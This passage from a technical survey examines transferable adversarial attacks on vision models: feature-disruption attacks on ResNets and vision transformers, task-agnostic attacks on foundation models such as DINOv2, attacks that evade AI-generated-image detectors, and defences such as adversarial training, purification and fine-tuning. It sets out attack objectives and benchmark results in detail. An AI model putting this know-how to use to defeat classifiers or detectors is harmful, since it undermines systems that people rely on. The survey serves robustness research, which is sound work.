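When the attacker used four source models at once (two ResNets and two VGG networks), FIA's success rate against the five defended models ranged from 75.8% to 90.9%, and DIM's from 65.9% to 83.6%. Models that fail this often against perturbations from unrelated classifiers are hardly robust, so FIA's advantage over DIM here is weak evidence of how FIA would perform against stronger training.

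### The adversarially trained model in the benchmark

The 2026 benchmark includes a model that used Wong's method, which makes it a better test than the Inception models. It also includes four other defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. DiffPure, NRP and HGD try to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, NRP uses a trained purifier, and HGD uses a denoiser trained to restore the classifier's high-level activations. The table gives success rates for selected attacks.

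| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | DiffPure | HGD | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 42.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 58.5 |
| FIA | 41.1 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 19.2 | 58.4 |
| BFA | 44.6 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| LTP | 41.1 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 69.8 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 88.9 | 98.1 | 92.5 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 93.2 | 86.4 |

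A higher clean error almost certainly explains why FIA scores 41.1% on the adversarially trained model but 12.6% on the plain ViT, as the tiny gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained model already suggested. Wang and colleagues do not report that model's clean error, but the lowest score for any attack on it is 38.4%, from a generator-based attack called ADA, and several weak attacks score between 39% and 40%. The model therefore probably misclassified about 38% of the images before any attack.

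On that assumption, the model gets about 62% of the clean images right, and an attack can only really succeed on those. FIA and LTP would then have fooled it on roughly 4% of them and BFA on 10%, compared with 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. LTP's low rate is the most striking, because LTP fools the undefended convolutional networks on more than 98% of images.

Targeted attacks can test this reading because clean errors hardly affect their success rate: a model that misclassifies a clean image rarely assigns it to the attacker's class. CFM, a targeted attack that mixes features from other clean images into the source network's feature maps, succeeds on 62.9% of images against MobileNetV2, 21.6% against the plain ViT, and only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model. Almost every other targeted attack in the benchmark also scores close to zero against the adversarially trained model.

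OPS is the exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2%. That number is hard to believe because the same attack reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The 45.2% figure is close to the adversarially trained model's ordinary error rate under a weak attack, so Wang and colleagues may have counted any wrong answer as a success in that case.

The adversarially trained model resists transferred perturbations but is still vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. Under direct attack at ε = 2, one eighth of the benchmark's perturbation budget, Wong's ImageNet classifier failed on more than half of the images. The benchmark does not state the ε used to train its own copy, but a direct attack at ε = 16 would presumably do far more damage than the transferred ones. The low scores for FIA, BFA and LTP mean that perturbations designed to disrupt an ordinary ResNet's features mostly fail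 to exploit this model's remaining weaknesses.

Feature attacks do better against the defences that clean the image. BFA and LTP defeat HGD on most images, even though HGD is trained to undo the kind of feature change that these attacks cause. But they remain far behind DRA and OPS against randomised smoothing and DiffPure. DRA, which retrains the source network and uses no feature objective, has the highest success rate in the benchmark against both the adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing.

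## Feature attacks built on vision transformers

Feature attacks computed on a ResNet fool a plain vision transformer (ViT) at most about half the time. An attacker can use a transformer as the source model instead, but this changes what the attack has to disrupt, because a transformer stores and combines features differently from a ResNet.

### Tokens, attention and layer normalisation

ViT-B/16, a common model, splits a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers. These numbers correspond to the channels at one location in a convolutional feature map. The model also adds a class token, which gathers information for the final answer.

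In each layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. The layer computes three lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the larger the share of the second token's value the first receives. These shares are positive and add up to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of values from the whole image. The layer adds this average to the original token through a skip connection. It then runs each token separately through a small feed-forward network and adds the output to that token.

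Before each of these two steps, layer normalisation subtracts the token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the four channels from earlier, (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), form one token. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2.04, so they normalise to about (1.47, −0.49, −0.73, −0.24). Dispersion reduction is meant to flatten such values. Moving them halfway to their mean gives (3.5, 1.5, 1.25, 1.75), with a standard deviation of 1.02, but these normalise to the same values as before. Software usually computes the standard deviation slightly differently, giving 1.70 instead of 1.47 for the first channel, but the original and flattened tokens still normalise to the same values.

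Uniform flattening within a token should therefore do little, because the next step receives the same input as before. It still has some effect, since the skip connection carries the flattened token forward. If the next step adds 2 to the second channel, the clean token becomes (5, 3, 0.5, 1.5) and the flattened one becomes (3.5, 3.5, 1.25, 1.75), where the dog's-ear channel is only equal to the second.

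Making different tokens alike should do more harm. Suppose a patch of dog gives the token (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5) and a patch of grass gives (1, 1, 4, 2). If an attack replaces both with their average, (3, 1, 2.25, 1.75), normalisation cannot restore the difference, and later layers can no longer distinguish the dog from the grass. This is reasoning from the architecture, not an experimental result.

### The feature diversity attack

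In *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues designed FDAP, a label-free attack that makes a ViT's tokens more alike. They had observed that tokens tend to become similar in the middle and later layers even without an attack, and tried to speed this up.

For the array of tokens z at one layer, with mean token z̄, they define feature diversity as

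r(z) = ‖z − z̄‖

which measures how far the tokens are from their mean. The attack changes the pixels to maximise

J = −Σₖ [log r(zₖ)]^β

over the chosen layers k, where β is a parameter meant to imitate the accelerating collapse. It can start from the clean image, because r already has a non-zero gradient there.

Gao and colleagues measure diversity just after the second normalisation in each layer, after attention has mixed the tokens but before the feed-forward network processes them. This choice also fits the argument about flattening, because the attack gains nothing from changes that normalisation would undo. The normalised dog and grass tokens have a diversity of about 2.18, which stays the same if each token is flattened uniformly but falls to zero if the tokens are made identical.

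The paper calls the differences between tokens "high-frequency components". The term covers any departure from the mean token, including the broad contrast between an object and its background, and does not refer specifically to fine pixel patterns.

Gao and colleagues chose which layers to attack by using centered kernel alignment to compare the layers of a distilled DeiT-B, a ViT variant, on 50 clean images. The layers formed three groups, and the team attacked the middle one, layers 5 to 9 in most models, because they judged the early features too uninformative and the late ones too specific to one model. They used layers 5 to 12 for the larger ViT-L and layers 17 to 20 for CaiT-S, a deeper transformer.

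The paper also decomposed each layer's attention matrix to see how strongly attention shrinks each component of the features. From layer 4 onwards, one value equalled 1 and almost all the others were near zero. The paper calls these values eigenvalues, although its decomposition produces singular values. Such attention gives every token nearly the same average.

That evidence concerns attention alone. The skip connection adds the original tokens back, and in the paper's measurements on one image, this restored some of the differences that attention had removed. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) shows that a transformer with skip connections can avoid the collapse. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that tokens do become more alike with depth, but that skip connections and normalisation can slow the process. Similar tokens are not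 always bad, and *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) proposes smoothing tokens on purpose to improve a model.

The attack works whichever side of this debate is right, as long as tokens differ on clean images and later layers use those differences. A natural tendency for tokens to collapse would explain why a small perturbation can remove those differences.

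### Results across architectures and tasks

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 and 30 steps of size 3. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed when ViT-L/16 was the source model. PNA is a label-based attack for transformers that ignores the gradient through the attention weights. Mixer-B/16 and ResMLP-24 also cut the image into patches, but they mix the patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.

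| Target model | Type | MI-FGSM | PNA | FDAP | FDAP with MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | transformer | 48.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| TNT-S | transformer | 28.4 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 35.0 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 24.2 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| Mixer-B/16 | fully connected | 35.1 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| ResMLP-24 | fully connected | 53.5 | 53.3 | 67.2 | 76.2 |

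FDAP's lead over PNA is 12 to 14 points on the fully connected networks but at most 3 points on the others. On ResNet-50, Patch-Fool, which concentrates on a few patches, reached 38.9%, slightly better than FDAP alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the high rates on fully connected networks to the feed-forward layers these networks share with transformers. The comparison included no other label-free feature attack, so it does not test whether making tokens alike works better than flattening or simple distance.

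FDAP did less well in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Of ten attacks designed for a transformer source, it had the second-lowest average success rate over the 13 target models, at 48.4%. ATT, which adjusts the gradients in each layer of the transformer but keeps a label loss, averaged 63.9%. The benchmark usually runs attacks for ten steps, so FDAP may have run for a third of its intended number of steps.

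The tests on other tasks are more relevant to whether the attack is task-agnostic. Gao and colleagues computed perturbations on three DeiT classifiers of different sizes and ran four models that perform other tasks on the perturbed images. The table gives the results for the two larger classifiers, DeiT-S and DeiT-B. Depth estimation is measured by the average error as a fraction of the true depth, so a higher number means more damage.

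| Target model | Task | Measure | Clean | DeiT-S as source | DeiT-B as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | object detection | mAP | 44.03 | 14.80 | 15.50 |
| SegFormer | segmentation | mIoU | 78.56 | 30.22 | 29.62 |
| ViTPose-B | human pose | average precision | 75.53 | 44.11 | 43.65 |
| Swin-v2-MIM | depth | relative error | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Detection and segmentation lost more than 60% of their clean scores, pose estimation lost about 42%, and depth error rose by 35%. DeiT-B, the larger of the two source models, had almost no advantage. The standard version of DETR takes its features from a ResNet and uses a transformer only afterwards, so the result on DETR suggests that the attack transfers across both task and backbone design. But the experiment has no comparison with random noise or a label-based attack, so it does not isolate how much of the damage comes from the feature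 objective.

### dSVA: two self-supervised sources

FDAP computes perturbations without labels, but its source models were trained on labelled photographs. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced dSVA, which avoids labels at both stages by attacking two ViT-B/16 networks trained on unlabelled images.

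DINO learned to produce matching representations of different views of the same image, which encourages it to represent overall shape. MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches, which requires it to represent more local texture. Wu and colleagues expected that attacking both would damage features that a wider range of target models use.

dSVA trains a generator network on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For each image x, the generator produces a perturbed version x′ and learns to minimise

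L = λ · cos(S₁F₁(x), S₁F₁(x′)) + (1 − λ) · cos(S₂F₂(x), S₂F₂(x′))

where cos is the cosine similarity, F₁ stands for DINO's keys and F₂ for MAE's queries, both at layer 10, and λ = 0.5.

To get the weights S₁ and S₂, Wu and colleagues take each network's attention from the class token to every patch of the clean image and average it over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Patches with high attention, often in the foreground, count for more. They also multiply the weights by 100, but this factor cancels out in a cosine similarity.

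Attention weighting helped when the generator trained against DINO or MAE alone. It sometimes reduced success slightly when the generator trained against both, mostly on targets that were already easy to fool, and it made the attack worse when the generator trained against an ordinary supervised ViT. Wu and colleagues attribute the last result to the supervised network's noisier attention maps.

Attacking keys and queries worked better than attacking a layer's final tokens, especially for MAE. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because keys and queries contain less noise. Layer normalisation may be another reason. Subtracting the mean from the dog token gives (3, −1, −1.5, −0.5), which lowers its cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.66, but the next normalisation removes this change. An attack on final tokens can therefore improve its objective without affecting the next step.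 Keys and queries are computed after normalisation, so an attack on them can't improve its objective this way.

Attack success rose with depth up to layer 10, the second to last, and fell at the last layer. Layer 10 is deeper than the middle layers that FDAP and most convolutional feature attacks use.

### How much the transformer source contributes

Wu and colleagues tested dSVA on six convolutional classifiers, five transformers and one fully connected network. BIA, from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, also trains a generator to disrupt features, while CDA trains one with a loss on a classifier's output. The table gives the average published success rate for each group of models at ε = 10.

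| Attack | Source model | Convolutional | Transformers | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 83.9 | 22.9 | 39.0 |
| BIA | supervised ViT-B/16 | 34.5 | 13.2 | 40.7 |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| CDA | supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.7 | 63.6 | 80.6 |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8 | 45.9 | 78.8 |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4 | 48.1 | 56.6 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 | 85.4 |

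Using both networks together instead of one raised the average over all 12 targets by 13.70 points. This fits the idea that shape and texture features complement each other, but attacks on two source networks often transfer better than attacks on one anyway. Separating these explanations would require testing a pair of networks with similar features, such as two versions of DINO.

The paper also claims that existing feature attacks cannot take full advantage of transformers. BIA's results support this, since its success on convolutional targets fell from 84% to 34% when a ViT replaced DenseNet-169 as the source. But on transformer targets, the label-based attack CDA, using the same supervised ViT, equalled the joint version of dSVA and beat both single-source versions. A transformer source can therefore be very effective without self-supervised training or a feature objective.

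In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, dSVA averaged 58.5%, compared with 75.1% for LTP, an older generator that maximises plain feature distance. Although dSVA uses transformer internals, it was not the better attack on transformers in general. It led slightly on the plain ViT (56.3% to 53.5%) but was far behind on PiT, Visformer and Swin.

Strong adversarial training also stopped most of dSVA's perturbations. On eight models trained this way, the joint version had an average success rate of only 18% even at ε = 16, and the version using DINO alone averaged 19%.

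dSVA is label-free in an unusually full sense, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on classification. They did include classes the source networks had not been trained to separate, such as types of aircraft. There it fooled one SENet-154 classifier on 89.9% of images, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier attack, but fooled a ResNet-50 on only 68.9%, compared with 96.2% for BIA. These tests show transfer between sets of categories, not between tasks.

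### The asymmetry between transformers and convolutional networks

Perturbations computed on a ViT fool convolutional networks more often than the reverse. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this with seven label-based attacks at ε = 16, and the table gives their success rates.

| Source model | Target model | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | 38.1 | 20.4 to 56.7 |
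| ViT-B/16 | Inception-v3 | 75.0 | 66.6 to 84.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | 17.2 to 48.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 79.9 | 60.6 to 89.5 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from differences in how the two kinds of network extract information. The last row suggests that much of it arises simply because the ViT is a harder target. Attacks built on ResNet-50 fool Inception-v3 slightly more often than attacks built on the ViT do, so the ViT is not an unusually strong source for this target.

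The ViT does have an advantage as a source against other kinds of network. Its perturbations fooled a fully connected Mixer on 92% of images on average, compared with 56% for those from Inception-v3. This agrees with FDAP's high success on the same type of network.

Reports differ on how well attacks built on transformers transfer to convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) states that perturbations do not transfer easily in either direction, because convolutional networks emphasise local texture and transformers emphasise global relationships. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports that attacks built on ViTs are notably less effective on convolutional targets. But in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), the strongest attack from a ViT-B fooled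 convolutional networks on 83.8% of images and other transformers on 84.7%. FDAP also showed no such drop in the benchmark, averaging 54% on the four convolutional networks and 46% on the three transformers other than its source.

Another explanation concerns image frequency, where low frequencies are broad changes across an image and high frequencies are fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on ViTs work through low and middle ones. *Season* (2026) measured the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the attack gradient as 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, and argues that the low-frequency part transfers better between architectures.

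If frequency were the main reason convolutional perturbations fail on a ViT, a ViT should be a clearly better source than a convolutional network even when the target is convolutional. The results of Zhang and colleagues only partly support this. Against ResNet-101, the ViT averaged 81% and Inception-v3 75%, but against Inception-v3, the ViT was about 5 points behind ResNet-50. Frequency may help explain the failure, but it does not give the ViT a consistent advantage as a source.

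## One foundation model, many tasks: the task-agnostic attacks of 2025

A vision foundation model is a large network, usually a vision transformer, that one developer trains on a very large set of images, mostly without labels. Other developers download it, often freeze its weights, and train a small head for each task. An attacker can download the same weights, so the source model and the target's backbone can be the same network. The attack then only needs to transfer between heads.

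Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of transfer separately in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They found that a label-free attack harms almost any task on the backbone it targets but rarely has much effect on a different backbone. They studied 18 vision transformers trained with seven methods, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results concern DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on a larger image collection.

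### Turning the output tokens around

The attack compares the backbone's features for the clean image x and the perturbed image x′. If f(x) stands for these features and μ for their average over many ordinary images, the attack changes the pixels to minimise

L(x′) = cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ)

The lowest possible value, −1, means the two sets of features point in opposite directions from the average. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the head.

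Subtracting μ matters if all images share a large common component. Suppose the clean features are (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), the average μ is (4, 1, 1, 2), and the attack changes the features to (3, 1, 1.5, 2.5). The plain cosine similarity is still 0.89, although everything that distinguished this image from the average has reversed. After subtraction, the similarity is −1. In practice, subtracting μ helped only a little. It lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% on MAE and by at most half a point on three other backbones.

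Like NRDM's objective, this one has a zero gradient at the clean image, because the similarity is already at its maximum there. But the printed algorithm starts from the clean image without adding noise, so either the code differs from it or rounding errors determine the direction of the first step.

The convolutional attacks worked best on middle layers, but this one targets the tokens that the backbone passes to the head. On DINOv2's smallest version, ViT-S, attacking the patch tokens of the last layer reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, while attacking those of layer 5 (of 12) reduced it only to 72.6%. Pulfer and colleagues found it puzzling that attacks on the middle layers were so weak. Attacking the last layer works well because the head uses that layer's output directly, and because an attacker who has the target's own backbone doesn't need to avoid overfitting to it.

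### Relative efficiency

To compare damage across tasks, Pulfer and colleagues used the damage from a task-specific attack as the unit. Such an attack has access to the head and maximises that task's own loss. The relative efficiency of any other attack is

η = 100 × (score under the attack − clean score) / (score under the task-specific attack − clean score)

The table gives results on PASCAL VOC images for DINOv2 ViT-S, with relative efficiency in brackets. A relative efficiency of 0% means no harm, and 100% means as much harm as the task-specific attack.

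| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 (0%) | 81.4 (0%) |
| Features, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| Features, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Features, both kinds of token | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Classification loss | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

The attack on patch tokens does nearly as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. On the larger ViT-B, it did slightly more damage to segmentation than the segmentation attack did (a relative efficiency of 102%), so the task-specific attack is a useful comparison but not an upper limit on damage.

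Pulfer and colleagues concluded that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks. That holds for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy at 40.6%, but hardly for the classification attack, which harmed segmentation about as much as the feature attack on the class token did. On ViT-B the classification attack did clearly more harm, lowering mIoU to 14.1, compared with 23.5 for the class-token attack. On both models, only the two feature attacks that included the patch tokens harmed each task more than the attack built for the other task.

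In the sample images, the classification attack mostly left the outlines of the segmented regions intact and changed the class assigned to them. The low mIoU doesn't show this. A system that needs only the outlines might still work.

Disrupting the patch tokens harms classification more than disrupting the class token does, for reasons that are less obvious. Attention passes some of the damage to the class token, whose cosine similarity to its clean value fell to −0.3 when the patch tokens were attacked. But it fell to −0.8 when the class token itself was attacked, so damage to the class token doesn't fully explain the difference. The classification head probably reads the patch tokens as well.

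### Retrieval, captions and questions

The same attack disrupted image retrieval, the task of searching a collection for photographs of the same building. On the easiest queries, the retrieval score of DINOv2 ViT-S fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The score of the largest version, ViT-G, fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so it was only slightly more robust.

PaliGemma, which describes images and answers questions about them, joins an image encoder called SigLIP to a language model. The attack used only the encoder. It lowered the caption score (CIDEr) from 131.4 to 16.4, accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 95.9% to 76.0%, and accuracy on open-ended questions from 76.9% to 41.6%. The yes-or-no result understates the damage, since guessing gets about half of those questions right.

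A similar problem affects the results on detectors of AI-generated images. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) attacks detectors with a frozen backbone and a small head that classifies images as real or fake. It includes an existing label-free attack that lowers the cosine similarity of the output features, with ε = 8. The table compares this attack with PGD on the full detector. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

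| Backbone | Clean AUC | AUC, label-free attack | Success rate, label-free attack | Success rate, PGD on the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.54 | 50% | 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.47 | 51% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 28% | 62% |

On CLIP and Swin, the attack reduced the detector to guessing, which makes it useless, although Musso and colleagues treat the success rates of 28% to 51% as a sign that the detectors resist this attack. The attack could not make the detector consistently wrong. The detector's decision probably depends on a small part of the features, and pushing the features far from their original direction need not push that part across the decision boundary.

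To make the detector consistently wrong, Musso and colleagues trained their own small head on labelled real and fake images and attacked its features. The success rate rose to 100% on CLIP and 99% on Swin, and a head trained on 100 images of each kind reached 98.5% on CLIP. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector's head but must know the task, so the method is not task-agnostic.

Some papers use "downstream-agnostic" in a narrower sense. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* trains a generator to give any image the same encoder features as a picture the attacker chooses, so that a classifier built on the encoder gives both the same label. The experiments change the dataset but not the task. On average across ten encoders, generators trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 100% of images from CIFAR-10, 93% from STL-10 and 61% from a set of animal photographs.

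### Eighteen backbones

Pulfer and colleagues then trained heads on all 18 backbones and tested perturbations from each backbone on every other. The feature attack was usually about as harmful as the task-specific attacks when tested on the backbone it was computed on, but it rarely transferred strongly to others. DINO and MSN, another model trained without labels, were the most vulnerable to perturbations from other backbones. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same model, but it still often failed, and the researchers found no clear pattern. The task-specific attacks transferred just as unreliably.

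These results seem to conflict with the earlier attacks, which did cross between backbones. NRDM, for instance, badly damaged RetinaNet and SegNet-Basic at ε = 16. But the perturbations of Pulfer and colleagues were much smaller. They set ε to 8 and also held every attack to an image quality of 40 decibels (dB), which is the stricter limit. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

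where r is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change in a pixel value. At 40 dB, r is 255/100, or about 2.6 grey levels. The table converts other budgets in the same way.

| Perturbation | Root-mean-square change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of Pulfer and colleagues | 2.6 | 40 dB |
| Their test with a larger budget | 6.4 | 32 dB |
| ε = 8, fully used at every pixel | 8 | 30 dB |
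| ε = 16, fully used at every pixel | 16 | 24 dB |

A perturbation that uses all of ε = 16 is about six times as large as one at 40 dB, though the real gap is somewhat smaller because most attacks leave some pixels short of the limit. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the shift in a sum is proportional to the size of the change, so a perturbation six times as large shifts the sum six times as far. The 40 dB perturbation, about 2.6 levels, is more than enough on the source model. A target with other weights responds less to the same pattern, so a small perturbation may not change its predictions.

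The smaller budget is probably not the whole explanation. Pulfer and colleagues repeated the test at 32 dB, using iBOT (a relative of DINO) as the source and three ways of searching for the perturbation: plain PGD, the momentum updates of MI-FGSM, and the block transformations of SIA. The table gives the classification accuracy left on three other ViT-B backbones.

| Search method | Objective | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
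|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | features | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD | label | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| Momentum | features | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| Momentum | label | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA | features | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA | label | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

Even a change of 6.4 levels lowered DINOv2's score by only five points with plain PGD, but a change of the same size lowered it by 51 with SIA. The search method therefore mattered much more than the objective, and part of the poor transfer at 40 dB must come from using plain PGD. The label loss transferred better with the two simpler methods and the feature loss slightly better with SIA, so this test gives little support to the idea that attacks transfer between backbones because they disrupt features.

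*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, gives further evidence that plain PGD overfits. It attacked DINOv2 ViT-S with ε = 3, which again gives roughly 40 dB, and used the feature objective for retrieval. PGD lowered the retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.5, but mirroring the perturbed images left to right before showing them to the network brought the score back to 82.0. If flipping the image stops a perturbation from working on the network it was computed for, the perturbation has little chance of working on a network with different weights. SIA's perturbations still worked after the flip, leaving a score of 4.0, and they also transferred best between backbones.

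A defender can exploit the same fragility. Blurring each image raised the retrieval score under SIA from 0.6 to 75.0, and lowered it on clean images only from 84.5 to 82.1. Blurring did more harm to PaliGemma's captions of clean images, lowering their SPICE score from 24.9 to 18.8, but it raised the score under SIA from 5.8 to 16.5.

### Fine-tuning the backbone

Some developers train the backbone further instead of freezing it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights W and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

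W′ = W + BA

Pulfer and colleagues used rank-8 corrections for the query and value matrices. In a ViT-B, each matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but its correction has only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 adjustable numbers, about 2% as many. The adapted backbone therefore stays close to the public one.

They fine-tuned three backbones on ImageNet classification and attacked them with perturbations computed on the public versions. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

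| Backbone | Attack | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning blocked most of the damage from both kinds of attack. The paper gives no clean accuracy for the fine-tuned models, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown. However, the fine-tuned DINOv2 scored 92.4% under attack, higher than the 90.5% the frozen version scored on clean images. After full fine-tuning, the feature attack was the weaker of the two on all three backbones.

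Full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. The captioner that Ganeshan and colleagues attacked was still vulnerable after long further training. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on ViT-B models pre-trained in one of three ways and then fine-tuned on one of ten image collections.

Their attack, DTA, lowers the cosine similarity between each clean token and its perturbed version, averaged over the tokens of a layer. It picks the layers separately for each image:

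1. Attack the first layer, and stop if the average similarity falls below 0.25.
2. Otherwise, attack all the layers in the upper two thirds of the network together.
3. Find the four layers whose similarity fell furthest, and run a new attack on those alone.

The most vulnerable layers were the first three in MAE, layers 7 to 9 in DINO, and the last two in a network trained with labels. This roughly fits what the networks learn, since MAE relies more on local detail and the other two training methods rely more on how deep features group images.

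With ε = 10, models made errors on 93% of images on average after full fine-tuning and 95% after LoRA. These rates include errors on clean images. NRDM, applied to one inner layer, reached 82% and 86%, so high error rates do not depend on choosing layers for each image. DTA was weakest against a DINO model fine-tuned to read house numbers, with an error rate of only 37%. Adversarial pre-training was a better defence, keeping the error rate below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

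Zheng and colleagues also attacked a detector and a segmentation network, both fine-tuned from MAE. DTA lowered the segmentation network's mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5 and the detector's mAP from 51.5 to 35.6, although for the detector they perturbed only a 448 by 448 corner of each image. An earlier attack in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) also remained effective after full fine-tuning of the encoder.

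The two sets of results differ in budget, layer and fine-tuning data. A perturbation that used all of ε = 10 would measure 28 dB, nearly four times the change at 40 dB. DTA and NRDM disrupt inner layers, while Pulfer and colleagues attacked the output, which fine-tuning may alter more. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the 92.4% is evidence that full fine-tuning stops small perturbations of the output features, but not that it stops feature attacks in general.

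### Attacking attention

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, June 2025) proposes a label-free attack that simultaneously targets the output features and the attention weights of the last layer. The paper tests the attack on CLIP, DINOv2 and vision transformers trained for classification.

The attention term multiplies each clean attention weight by the perturbed weight in the same position, averages the products over all pairs of patches, and adds the results for the different attention heads:

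L_attention = Σₕ mean over r, c of (A_clean[h, r, c] · A_perturbed[h, r, c])

Here A[h, r, c] is the share of attention that patch r gives to patch c in head h. Suppose a patch originally divides its attention among three patches as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If this stays unchanged, the patch contributes 0.54 to the term. Spreading the attention evenly lowers the contribution to 0.33, and reversing it to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) lowers it to 0.18. Minimising the term therefore moves attention to patches that had received little, much as FDA strengthens weak activations. Because the sum leaves out the class token, the attack can also take a shortcut and reduce the term to zero by moving all of every patch's attention to that token.

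The second term is the distance between the clean and perturbed output features. The paper's formula adds this distance to the attention term and minimises the total, which would keep the features close to their clean values. This must be a sign error, since the text describes pushing the features apart and the attack clearly does so. The attack rebalances the two terms at each of its 250 steps so that they are the same size.

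The table compares the full attack with each term alone. The first two rows use ε = 2, and the others use ε = 8. Higher numbers mean more damage in the first two rows and for depth error. CIDEr is on the same scale as before.

| Task and model | Measure | Clean | Features only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | success rate | – | 97.9 | 86.4 | 98.4 |
| Finding captions for images, CLIP | success rate | – | 99.8 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
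| Captioning, BLIP-2 | CIDEr | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-S | mIoU | 42.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Depth, DINOv2 ViT-S | error | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Attacking the features did more harm to classification and retrieval, while attacking attention did more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues argue that classification needs an overall impression of the image, while captioning, segmentation and depth estimation need the relations between its parts. But the attention term in the formula ignores the row of weights with which the class token gathers information, and classifiers and CLIP take their output from that token, which may be a simpler explanation. An attention term that included this row might do more harm to classification and retrieval.

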